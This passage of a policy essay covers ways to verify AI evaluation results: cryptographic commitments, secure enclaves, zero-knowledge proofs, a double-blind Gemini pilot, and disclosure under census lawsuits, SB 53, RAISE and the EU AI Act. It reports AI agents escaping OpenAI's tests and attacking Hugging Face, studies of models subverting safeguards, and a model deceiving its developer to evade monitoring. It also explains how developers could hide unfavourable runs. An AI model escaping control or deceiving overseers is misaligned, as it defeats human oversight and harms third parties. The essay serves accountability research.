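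The duty to list refused requests partly makes up for such limits, for the same reason that marked redactions are better than unmarked ones. Apollo Research has a similar right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, where a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own safeguards (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

By early December Apollo had used that freedom. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so Apollo might not be able to determine whether the models can act against users. If the pilot ends without finding a problem, readers will know that this could reflect limited access rather than safe models.

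### The OpenAI dismissals

Reviewers also depend on employees who can explain what the documents leave out, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that an internal investigation found they had broken the company's rules on sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "significant breach of trust." It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

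The researchers reject this account, accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, and say that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

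Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still share something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule in a way that frightens other staff. An outsider would need to see the messages and the applicable rules to judge who was right, but OpenAI's investigation was internal.

Whoever was right, the dispute over contact with METR may make employees less open with future reviewers, because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs after it. METR managed to interview only one Anthropic employee in 2025, when talking to reviewers carried no obvious risk. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilot have a section on discussions with employees. Clear rules of this kind could reassure staff about what they may tell a reviewer, as long as the company doesn't make them so narrow that they exclude the useful answers.

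## Proving a result without revealing the model or the test

Readers of METR's reviews have to trust METR, which had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. Cryptography can remove the need for some of that trust. The weakest tool is a commitment, which fixes the contents of a test in advance, but readers must still trust whoever later inspects the files. A secure enclave runs the test on sealed hardware and signs the result, so readers mainly have to trust the maker of the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, and requires very little trust in anyone.

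### Fixing the test in advance

A commitment is a short code that a program computes from a file. The program, called a hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of, say, 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. The developer publishes

c = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function, m is the file and r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret for now. Without r, a reader could guess the contents of a short file. If it held only the number of runs, the reader could hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which code matched.

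Before its test, the hypothetical developer with 200 hacking exercises might commit to the model's weights, the exercises, and the grading program with its settings. It keeps the files, runs the test and publishes the score of 62 percent. Later it gives a reviewer the files and the random numbers, and the reviewer recomputes the codes. If they match the original codes, the developer did not replace hard exercises with easy ones after seeing the results. To hide such a change, it would have needed two different files with the same code. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts for a code of this length, far more than any computer could make.

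An easier way for the developer to cheat is to commit to five versions of the settings and later open only the one that scored best, which works unless a public log numbers every commitment. Another is to make up the score, because a commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the test. To catch an invented score, the reviewer has to rerun at least part of the test. Suppose the developer committed to each of its 200 transcripts separately and invented ten of them. A reviewer who reran 20 randomly chosen exercises would have a 66 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten, and rerunning 50 would raise the chance to 95 percent. This works only if a rerun reproduces a genuine transcript exactly, so the developer must also commit to the source of the model's randomness.

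The Census Bureau could have published a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from its original 2010 data. The code would have revealed nothing about any respondent. Historians could have used it in 2082 to confirm that the released file was the one the Bureau had used, but it would not have helped users before then.

### Running the test on sealed hardware

When someone sends a job to another person's computer, the owner can cheat by reading the data, or by running a different program and returning false results. An enclave is supposed to prevent both, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

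The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an owner who copies the memory cannot read it. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation.

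Before sending any files, a user checks that the signature is genuine, that the report includes a random number the user has just supplied, which shows the report is new, and that the hashes match the expected software. To know which program a hash stands for, someone has to build the program from its public source code and get an identical file.

In the example, suppose the exercises belong to a government institute and the weights to the developer. Both check the attestation and send their files encrypted. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and shuts down. The public gets the hashes, the score and the signature, and neither side sees the other's files. To fake the score, someone would have to extract the chip's secrets, get the manufacturer to certify a false chip, or exploit a flaw in the hardware or software.

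In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype whose enclave posts an attestation to a public log when it starts and another when it has a result. This should make it harder to hide bad runs, because the computer's owner cannot read the score inside the enclave, and stopping the test early would leave a start in the log with no result. The paper cites several published attacks on enclaves, including one that tampers with memory addresses. Running the same test on several brands of chip would make a false result less likely, but an attacker would need to break only one of them to leak the files.

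The prototype ran on ordinary processors, since the enclaves it used had no access to a graphics chip (GPU), the hardware that normally runs AI models. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit the model into the enclave, they stored its weights with less precision:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, more precise weights |
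|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction says that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio is for the processors outside the enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. Only a factor of 2.2 came from the enclave, and the rest came from doing without a GPU. If the 200 hacking exercises produced 20 million tokens, generating them would take 126 days and $1,160 on the prototype, or 27.5 hours and $24 on the GPU.

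The full and compressed models' scores also differed, by 7.5 points on MMLU. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave certify that it made the compressed model from the full one, so that a developer can offer an audit of the compressed model as an approximation of an audit of the full one. The certificate doesn't show that the two models behave alike.

GPUs with their own enclaves have since removed most of the extra running time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. At 7 percent, the 27.5-hour test would take about two hours longer.

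The other obstacle was model size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described protection that covered only one GPU at a time, which is too little for the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a newer generation of GPUs that also encrypts the links between them, so one enclave can span several.

### The double-blind pilot

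Anthropic and the UK's AI institute tested the idea in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The test ran in a GPU enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Preparing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call, and only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was machine time. Both sides could read all the code, including the model's design, which a developer would be unlikely to accept for a commercial model.

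The first trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google let two outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in an enclave on Google Cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, which Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes as a nonprofit trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal."

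| | AVERI | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons | The institute's own private set |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime | Drawing out harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Earlier exposure | No model had ever processed them | Unreleased |
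| Published score | None | None |

The evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google to prevent contamination, and Google wanted to keep its weights from the evaluators. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. Google and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare their files.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
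3. Each side requests an attestation.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, which may have parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.

The blacked-out code in step 6 is the hardest part. Google's code for running the model contains trade secrets, but an evaluator who approves it unread might approve a line that copies the prompts to Google. The proposed solution is a program that certifies that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code cannot either.

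The pilot did not fully achieve this. Google's model relied on proprietary components, and replacing them with public ones would have been too much work, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted," a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

The technical report gives no score, number of prompts or price. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI sent Google a confidential report with qualitative and small-scale quantitative findings. The public therefore learned that two organizations could run such a test, but nothing about how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaved. AVERI took no payment, although it accepts free computing credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

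A published score from AVERI's test would still have depended partly on trust in AVERI, whose staff decrypted and graded the answers. The attestation covered how the model produced the answers but not how AVERI graded them. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, both steps took place inside the enclave.

The report puts the computing overhead at under 5 percent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, not from the pilot. It lists legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but does not give the hours they took. The model was also an easy case. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to more than a year before the pilot, and MINT Research notes that Google had called the model the fastest and cheapest of its family. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list a Google affiliation, but the report openly describes the pilot's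 weaknesses.

### When the tested company owns the cloud

Google supplied the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. The value of the attestation depends on what Google might have tried:

| What Google might have tried | What stood in the way | Whom AVERI still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts from memory | Encryption by the processor and the GPU | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Running different software from what was agreed | The hashes in the attestation | Google, whose services signed and verified the report |
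| Hiding a leak in the enclave's operating system | Public source code and an outside check of the build process | Google, because nobody else can reproduce its builds |
| Hiding a leak in the code that runs the model | Code review and the list of permitted operations | Google, for the parts AVERI could not inspect |
| Supplying a better-behaved model than the one customers use | Nothing in the attestation | Google |

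Attestation mostly settles the first worry, that the owner of the machines could look inside. The other four still involve trusting Google. The builds are a problem because they include Google's private signing keys. An outsider who compiles the same source code therefore gets a different file and can't confirm what code the hash represents.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the pilot, adds that Google could not see the answers either. Both statements are probably true of the pilot, since Google had little to gain from stealing a few prompts in a public trial of an old model. But they are stronger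 than the technical report supports. The difference would matter more in the uses Isaac and colleagues have in mind, such as cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

Some of this is easy to improve. In the 2024 trial, neither participant owned the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. The Google pilot could be repeated on another company's cloud, with a verifier that the evaluator chose. That would remove Google from the second row of the table, and also from the third if that cloud's operating system had reproducible builds. It would not help with Google's own code or the choice of model.

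### Replacing the trusted chip with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on who owns the computer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, were the first to demonstrate such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, h, a hash of the test, t, and a score, together with a proof of this statement:

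There are weights W with H(W) = h and a test X with H(X) = t such that running W on X gives a score of 62 percent.

Anyone can check the proof within seconds without learning anything else about W or X, but the developer must have both to compute it. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides the test from readers but not from the company being tested, so it would not have solved the evaluators' problem in the Google pilot. It suits a developer that wants outsiders to believe the result of its own private test.

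The proof turns a long calculation into something a reader can spot-check. In simplified form, software breaks the calculation into small steps, such as single multiplications, and encodes them in two polynomials. A(z) describes what the developer's computer did, and B(z) describes what the rules require. If every step is correct, A and B are identical. If even one step is wrong, they differ, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The developer commits to both polynomials and then has to show that they agree at a random point, which a hash of the commitment determines. If there are p possible points, a false proof passes with a probability of at most

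d / p.

With 10 million steps and 10^30 possible points, a cheat has a 1 in 10^23 chance of passing the check without breaking the underlying cryptography. Random terms mixed into the polynomials keep the values at the checked point from revealing the weights. South and colleagues' version also needs a file of starting values generated from secret numbers. The file's creators are supposed to destroy those numbers, because anyone who has them could forge proofs.

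The drawback is that proofs take a lot of computation to produce. The largest language model in the paper's table of computing requirements, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B. One proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key, and each generated token needs its own proof. A 500-token answer would take 16 days to prove, unless many computers shared the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

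Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, needed six and a half minutes to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026), from November, compares newer systems in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. Multiplying its figures by 32 billion parameters and 20 million tokens gives a rough idea of what a large test would take on one GPU:

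| System | Model measured | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Time for the large test | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | 224 days | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 | 4–6 days | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 | 4 days | Yes |

Part of the improvement comes from better GPUs. The estimates are also optimistic for long transcripts, because proving takes longer per token as the text grows, and FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens. Proving remains slow without a GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports almost nine minutes for 16 tokens with the large version of GPT-2.

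The developer must also spend time committing to the weights, but only once, before the first proof. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to the weights and then proving a 512-token text took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. For its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the total was about half an hour, of which the proof took only 131 seconds.

In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered zero-knowledge proofs of what a model computes, and described the cost for frontier models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability." That assessment is reasonable for a service that must prove every answer to every customer, but it now looks too pessimistic for a single test. A developer can publish the score at once and the proof days later, an approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove."

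Results from hacking exercises are harder to prove than results from multiple-choice questions. The model sends commands to a simulated network, and its next step depends on the network's reply. If a proof covered only the model, the developer could invent the replies, so the proof would also have to cover the network's software. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with programming tests, where someone has to run the model's code. An enclave can hold both the model and the network, so it is currently the more practical choice for such tests.

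### Correct calculations, misleading scores

An attestation or proof can be valid even if the test is bad. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." For example, OpenAI could have proved GPT-5.6 Sol's original score on HLE-Physics, even though many of the questions were faulty.

Correct execution also does not show that the test drew out everything the model can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9 percent in another, and either result could have had a valid proof. If a low score makes a model look safer, the developer can choose a weak setup, commit to it in advance and prove the result. An outside tester with access to the model's inner workings would be harder to fool, and enclaves may make such access easier to grant. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave vendor, describes a design by the Brussels think tank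 Pour Demain in which testers can record and steer some of a model's internal signals, while the enclave restricts what they take away.

Finally, the tested model may not be the one that customers use. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge answers they have already received. The developer must then prove that the model with the published hash produced them. If it secretly gives a share q of its answers with a cheaper model, n random challenges expose it with probability

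1 − (1 − q)^n.

For a share of 5 percent, 60 challenges give a 95 percent chance of detection. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* makes each challenge take much less computing time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the developer needs only 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the full record of a calculation, and then opens a small part of it for inspection. But each inspection reveals some of the weights, so many challenges could reveal much of the model. Schnabl and colleagues would instead run the customer's conversation in an enclave that loads only the audited model.

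These checks identify a model's weights, but customers use a service that also includes safeguards and the developer's instructions to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a hash of the weights would not distinguish them. To show that a safety result applies to the product on sale, the developer would also have to commit to the safeguards and instructions, and repeat the test whenever it changed them.

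## Disclosure required by courts and legislation

A developer can refuse to publish its settings, admit a reviewer or prove a result unless a court or legislature requires it to. The Census Bureau had to release information in three lawsuits over the 2020 census, although one of them was not about disclosure.

### Alabama's challenge to differential privacy

In March 2021 Alabama, one of its congressmen and two voters sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, which they said would give the state deliberately skewed data for drawing districts. They did not ask how swapping worked, but the Bureau told them because it had to explain why it was giving up that method. Abowd's sworn statements were part of that defense.

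The plaintiffs lost their main motion in June. In *Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama decided the motion on who may sue and when, not on statistics. For example, Alabama relied on a statute that lets an "aggrieved person" challenge an unlawful statistical method, but the statute lists residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress, not states. The case ended that September without prejudice, according to Loyola Law School's *Alabama v. U.S. Dep’t of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021), so the plaintiffs could have sued again.

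Nobody therefore tested Abowd's account at trial. A judge deciding such a motion takes uncontradicted sworn statements as true. The opinion repeats that swapping kept each block's total and voting-age populations constant, but it cites only the Bureau's filing, so it does not independently confirm the disputed matching keys. Abowd's account is more credible because he gave it under oath, but the oath did not require him to be complete, and he left out the swap rate.

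### Fair Lines and the word "whereby"

The Fair Lines America Foundation requested data from the Census Bureau under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. In 2020 the Bureau had incomplete records for some dormitories, prisons and nursing homes, so it added estimated residents to its count, a method called imputation. Fair Lines eventually narrowed its request to the total number of people the Bureau had added this way in each state.

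FOIA exempts records that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and the Census Bureau cited two sections of Title 13 as such statutes. In *Fair Lines America Foundation Inc. v. US Department of Commerce* (2022), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the first, Section 8(b). That section lets the Bureau release tables that do not disclose what a particular respondent reported. A state total does not disclose any respondent's answers, and no respondent had reported the imputed residents.

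Section 9 forbids "any publication whereby" a person's data can be identified. A 1953 dictionary listed "by the help of which" as one meaning of "whereby," and Jackson concluded that the ban covers a figure that would merely help someone identify a respondent. The Bureau argued that each additional exact figure makes its noisy tables easier to reconstruct. Ruggles, this time as Fair Lines' expert, replied that nobody could possibly use these counts to identify anyone.

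Jackson was inclined to agree that the risk was remote, but ruled that the Bureau could withhold the numbers. Under FOIA, the agency's reasons only have to be logical or plausible, even if the other side's are better, and under section 9 the exposure of a single person is enough to justify withholding.

On this reading, the Bureau could withhold almost any exact statistic, since nearly all of them help an attacker a little. A demographer who requested the swap rate would probably lose too, because the rate would help an attacker more obviously than a state's count of imputed residents would. Outsiders still learned more about the swapping from the suit, because it produced Abowd's outline.

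### Phillips and the noisy measurement files

In July 2022 Justin Phillips, a professor at Columbia University, requested two noisy measurement files, one from the 2010 records and one from the 2020 census. These files hold TopDown's counts before post-processing. He sued in October, and the U.S. Census Bureau (2022) denied both requests by letter in December.

The Bureau no longer had the 2010 file. Staff had deleted it that March, four months before the request, along with the rest of about 700 experimental versions. Each version took up about 950 gigabytes, or 665 terabytes in total, and no retention schedule required the Bureau to keep them. The Bureau withheld the 2020 file under section 9, citing the Fair Lines decision from four months earlier, and suggested that Phillips apply to study the file at a secure research data center.

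The Bureau then changed its mind. According to the settlement in *Phillips v. United States Bureau of the Census* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023), an internal committee approved the release of a newly made 2010 file in January 2023 and of the 2020 file in March. The Bureau published the 2010 file on April 3. A week later the judge signed an order requiring the Bureau to give Phillips the noisy counts without the usual supporting work if it had not published the 2020 file by August 23.

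Section 9 did not change between December and March, so it left the Bureau more discretion than the letter implied. Releasing the noisy counts was also easy to justify, because TopDown's privacy guarantee already applies to them and publishing them uses no more of the privacy-loss budget.

The lawsuit probably did more to secure a deadline for the release than to bring about the decision itself. The Bureau cited public demand as its reason, and the court later denied Phillips his legal fees. Blutstein (2024), in *Court opinion issued Jan. 22, 2024*, reports that the court denied the fees because the Bureau had been preparing to release records well before the request and its refusal of the request had been reasonable. The court did accept that Phillips had won a comparable file by a fixed date.

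Phillips could get a new 2010 file because the Bureau still had the census records and could run TopDown again. An AI developer that deletes a transcript may be unable to recreate it, so a disclosure requirement does little unless developers must also keep their transcripts.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applied from January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025)). Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislation database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. When such a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of

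- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own published safety framework.

A system card can contain all these disclosures. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These rules therefore don't restrict how a company reports scores in mathematics or office work.

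The company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These safeguards are weaker because companies need only publish summaries. Leaving the number of runs out of a summary is not a redaction, so the company does not have to explain the omission or keep the number on record. The disclosure rules also do not require it to preserve test settings, transcripts or unreported runs, so it could delete them, as the Census Bureau deleted its noisy files. The legislature did consider outside checking in one respect, telling the state's Department of Technology to favor definitions that let outsiders verify whether the law covers a company.

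Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so nobody can request them as Phillips requested the noisy files. Reports of serious incidents are also exempt, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized, aggregated information about them each year.

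The text of the law in AGORA does not require outside evaluation. A company must describe its approach to using third parties and the extent to which they took part, but it may report that they took no part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

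### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, with agreed changes that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The final version dates from March 27, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it is not yet in force as of December 2026.

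The RAISE Act's evaluation rules are close to California's. According to PolicyRisk's outline of the bill, large developers will have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the role of third parties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that a system card can serve as the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the grounds for redaction, the duty to explain redactions where possible and the five-year retention period, all of which match California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

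The changes removed one useful check. The original bill would have let the public see a redacted safety protocol and the state's Attorney General read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules, so New York could ask for more later. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The items PolicyRisk lists for that statement concern names, addresses and owners, not test results.

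Federal law could still displace parts of both statutes. Each lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, as Davis Polk notes of New York's. A much broader proposal to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, according to the California Attorney General, who had opposed it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

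### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU requires AI companies to disclose much more to its regulator than to the public. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. A company whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The company must document the results and supply them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

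The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model, which describes the model's evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine the signatory's safeguards.

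The Code also goes further than either state by calling for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The evaluator's level of access is less settled, because "appropriate" access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The time for testing can also be short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

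### One result under three sets of rules

Suppose the invented developer runs its 200 hacking exercises five times and gets 54, 56, 58, 60 and 62 percent. It reports only the 54 percent result to make the model look safer.

| Rules | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | Who could find the other four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary giving 54 percent | The same summary | The Attorney General, in an investigation, if the records still exist |
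| New York, from 2027 | A summary giving 54 percent | The same, unless the new office asks for more | State investigators, if the records still exist |
| EU, for a signatory of the Code | A summary, perhaps without the figure | A description of the test and at least five samples | The AI Office, by asking for further records |

In California the omission could be illegal, depending on the company's framework. Two of the omitted runs reached 60 percent. If the framework requires stronger safeguards at that level, reporting only the 54 percent result looks materially misleading. If the threshold is 90 percent, the omitted runs probably make no difference to the assessment. Someone reading the summary might not have enough information to suspect either situation.

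If the EU's samples all came from the reported run, they would not reveal the other runs. They are also a weak test for invented results. If ten of the 200 transcripts were false, five random samples would include at least one false transcript only 23 percent of the time. The company also draws the samples itself. An outside evaluator who repeated the exercises on the same model would probably get about 58 percent, which is too close to 54 percent to show that the company had selected which run to report.

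### Arguments over mandatory disclosure

California's legislature justified SB 53 by finding that developers' voluntary reports were not all "consistent and sufficient." A legal requirement can also address selective publication, which voluntary reporting cannot, because a company has the most reason to withhold results that embarrass it. But to do so, the law has to specify the details, including which evaluation runs to report, because a developer required only to summarize its results can still choose which runs to include.

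The main objection concerns security. Deep access could lead to leaks, and Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries manage comparable risks with temporary accounts, supervised visits and on-site reading rooms. The objection hardly applies to a duty to state the number of runs.

Trade secret claims are harder to judge from outside, because only the company knows how a competitor could use a given detail. Fair Lines could make a judge examine the Bureau's reasons, although a plausible explanation was enough to defeat it. A reader who doubts a redaction under SB 53 cannot get such a hearing and depends on the Attorney General to pursue the matter.

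Disclosure also takes staff time and can delay a release. California limits this burden by exempting smaller companies from the fullest reports, and Charnock and colleagues suggest standard protocols and a single contact person for evaluators. They reason that the benefits of outside assessment might outweigh the burden, since companies often volunteer for it. But companies volunteer when the terms suit them, so this is weak support for a legal duty, which matters most when companies would otherwise decline.

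Mandatory reporting also risks changing what companies measure. SB 53 covers assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework. A developer worried about a result could first run the test as ordinary research, and make it a formal assessment only if the score was favorable. The law's wording makes this possible, but that is not evidence that any company does it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

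On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that began in the company's tests. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint also reports that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

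SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack that injured nobody and did limited damage could count only under the fourth.

The state had already subpoenaed the records, as the California Attorney General announced at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), but it was dissatisfied with the response. According to the complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The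 state still has to prove these allegations.

The suit could well bring evaluation records into evidence. Its caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. To prove this, the state will want to show how well OpenAI isolated its test environment, which safeguards it had removed, what its monitors recorded and what its staff knew. The agents' transcripts would be central to that case. Each side in a California lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a party to produce them unless they are privileged.

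Scores unrelated to the attack, such as those on ARC-AGI-3, would probably not be part of the case. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits in 0 percent of cases might be included, but only if the state argued that such figures falsely reassured the public. OpenAI can also ask the judge to seal trade secrets, and a settlement could end the case before anyone files the records in open court.

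The public may therefore learn mainly what OpenAI chooses to file in its own defense, much as it learned about swapping from Abowd. But California's lawyers could check OpenAI's sworn account against the transcripts and challenge it in court, while Alabama and Fair Lines never saw the Bureau's original data.
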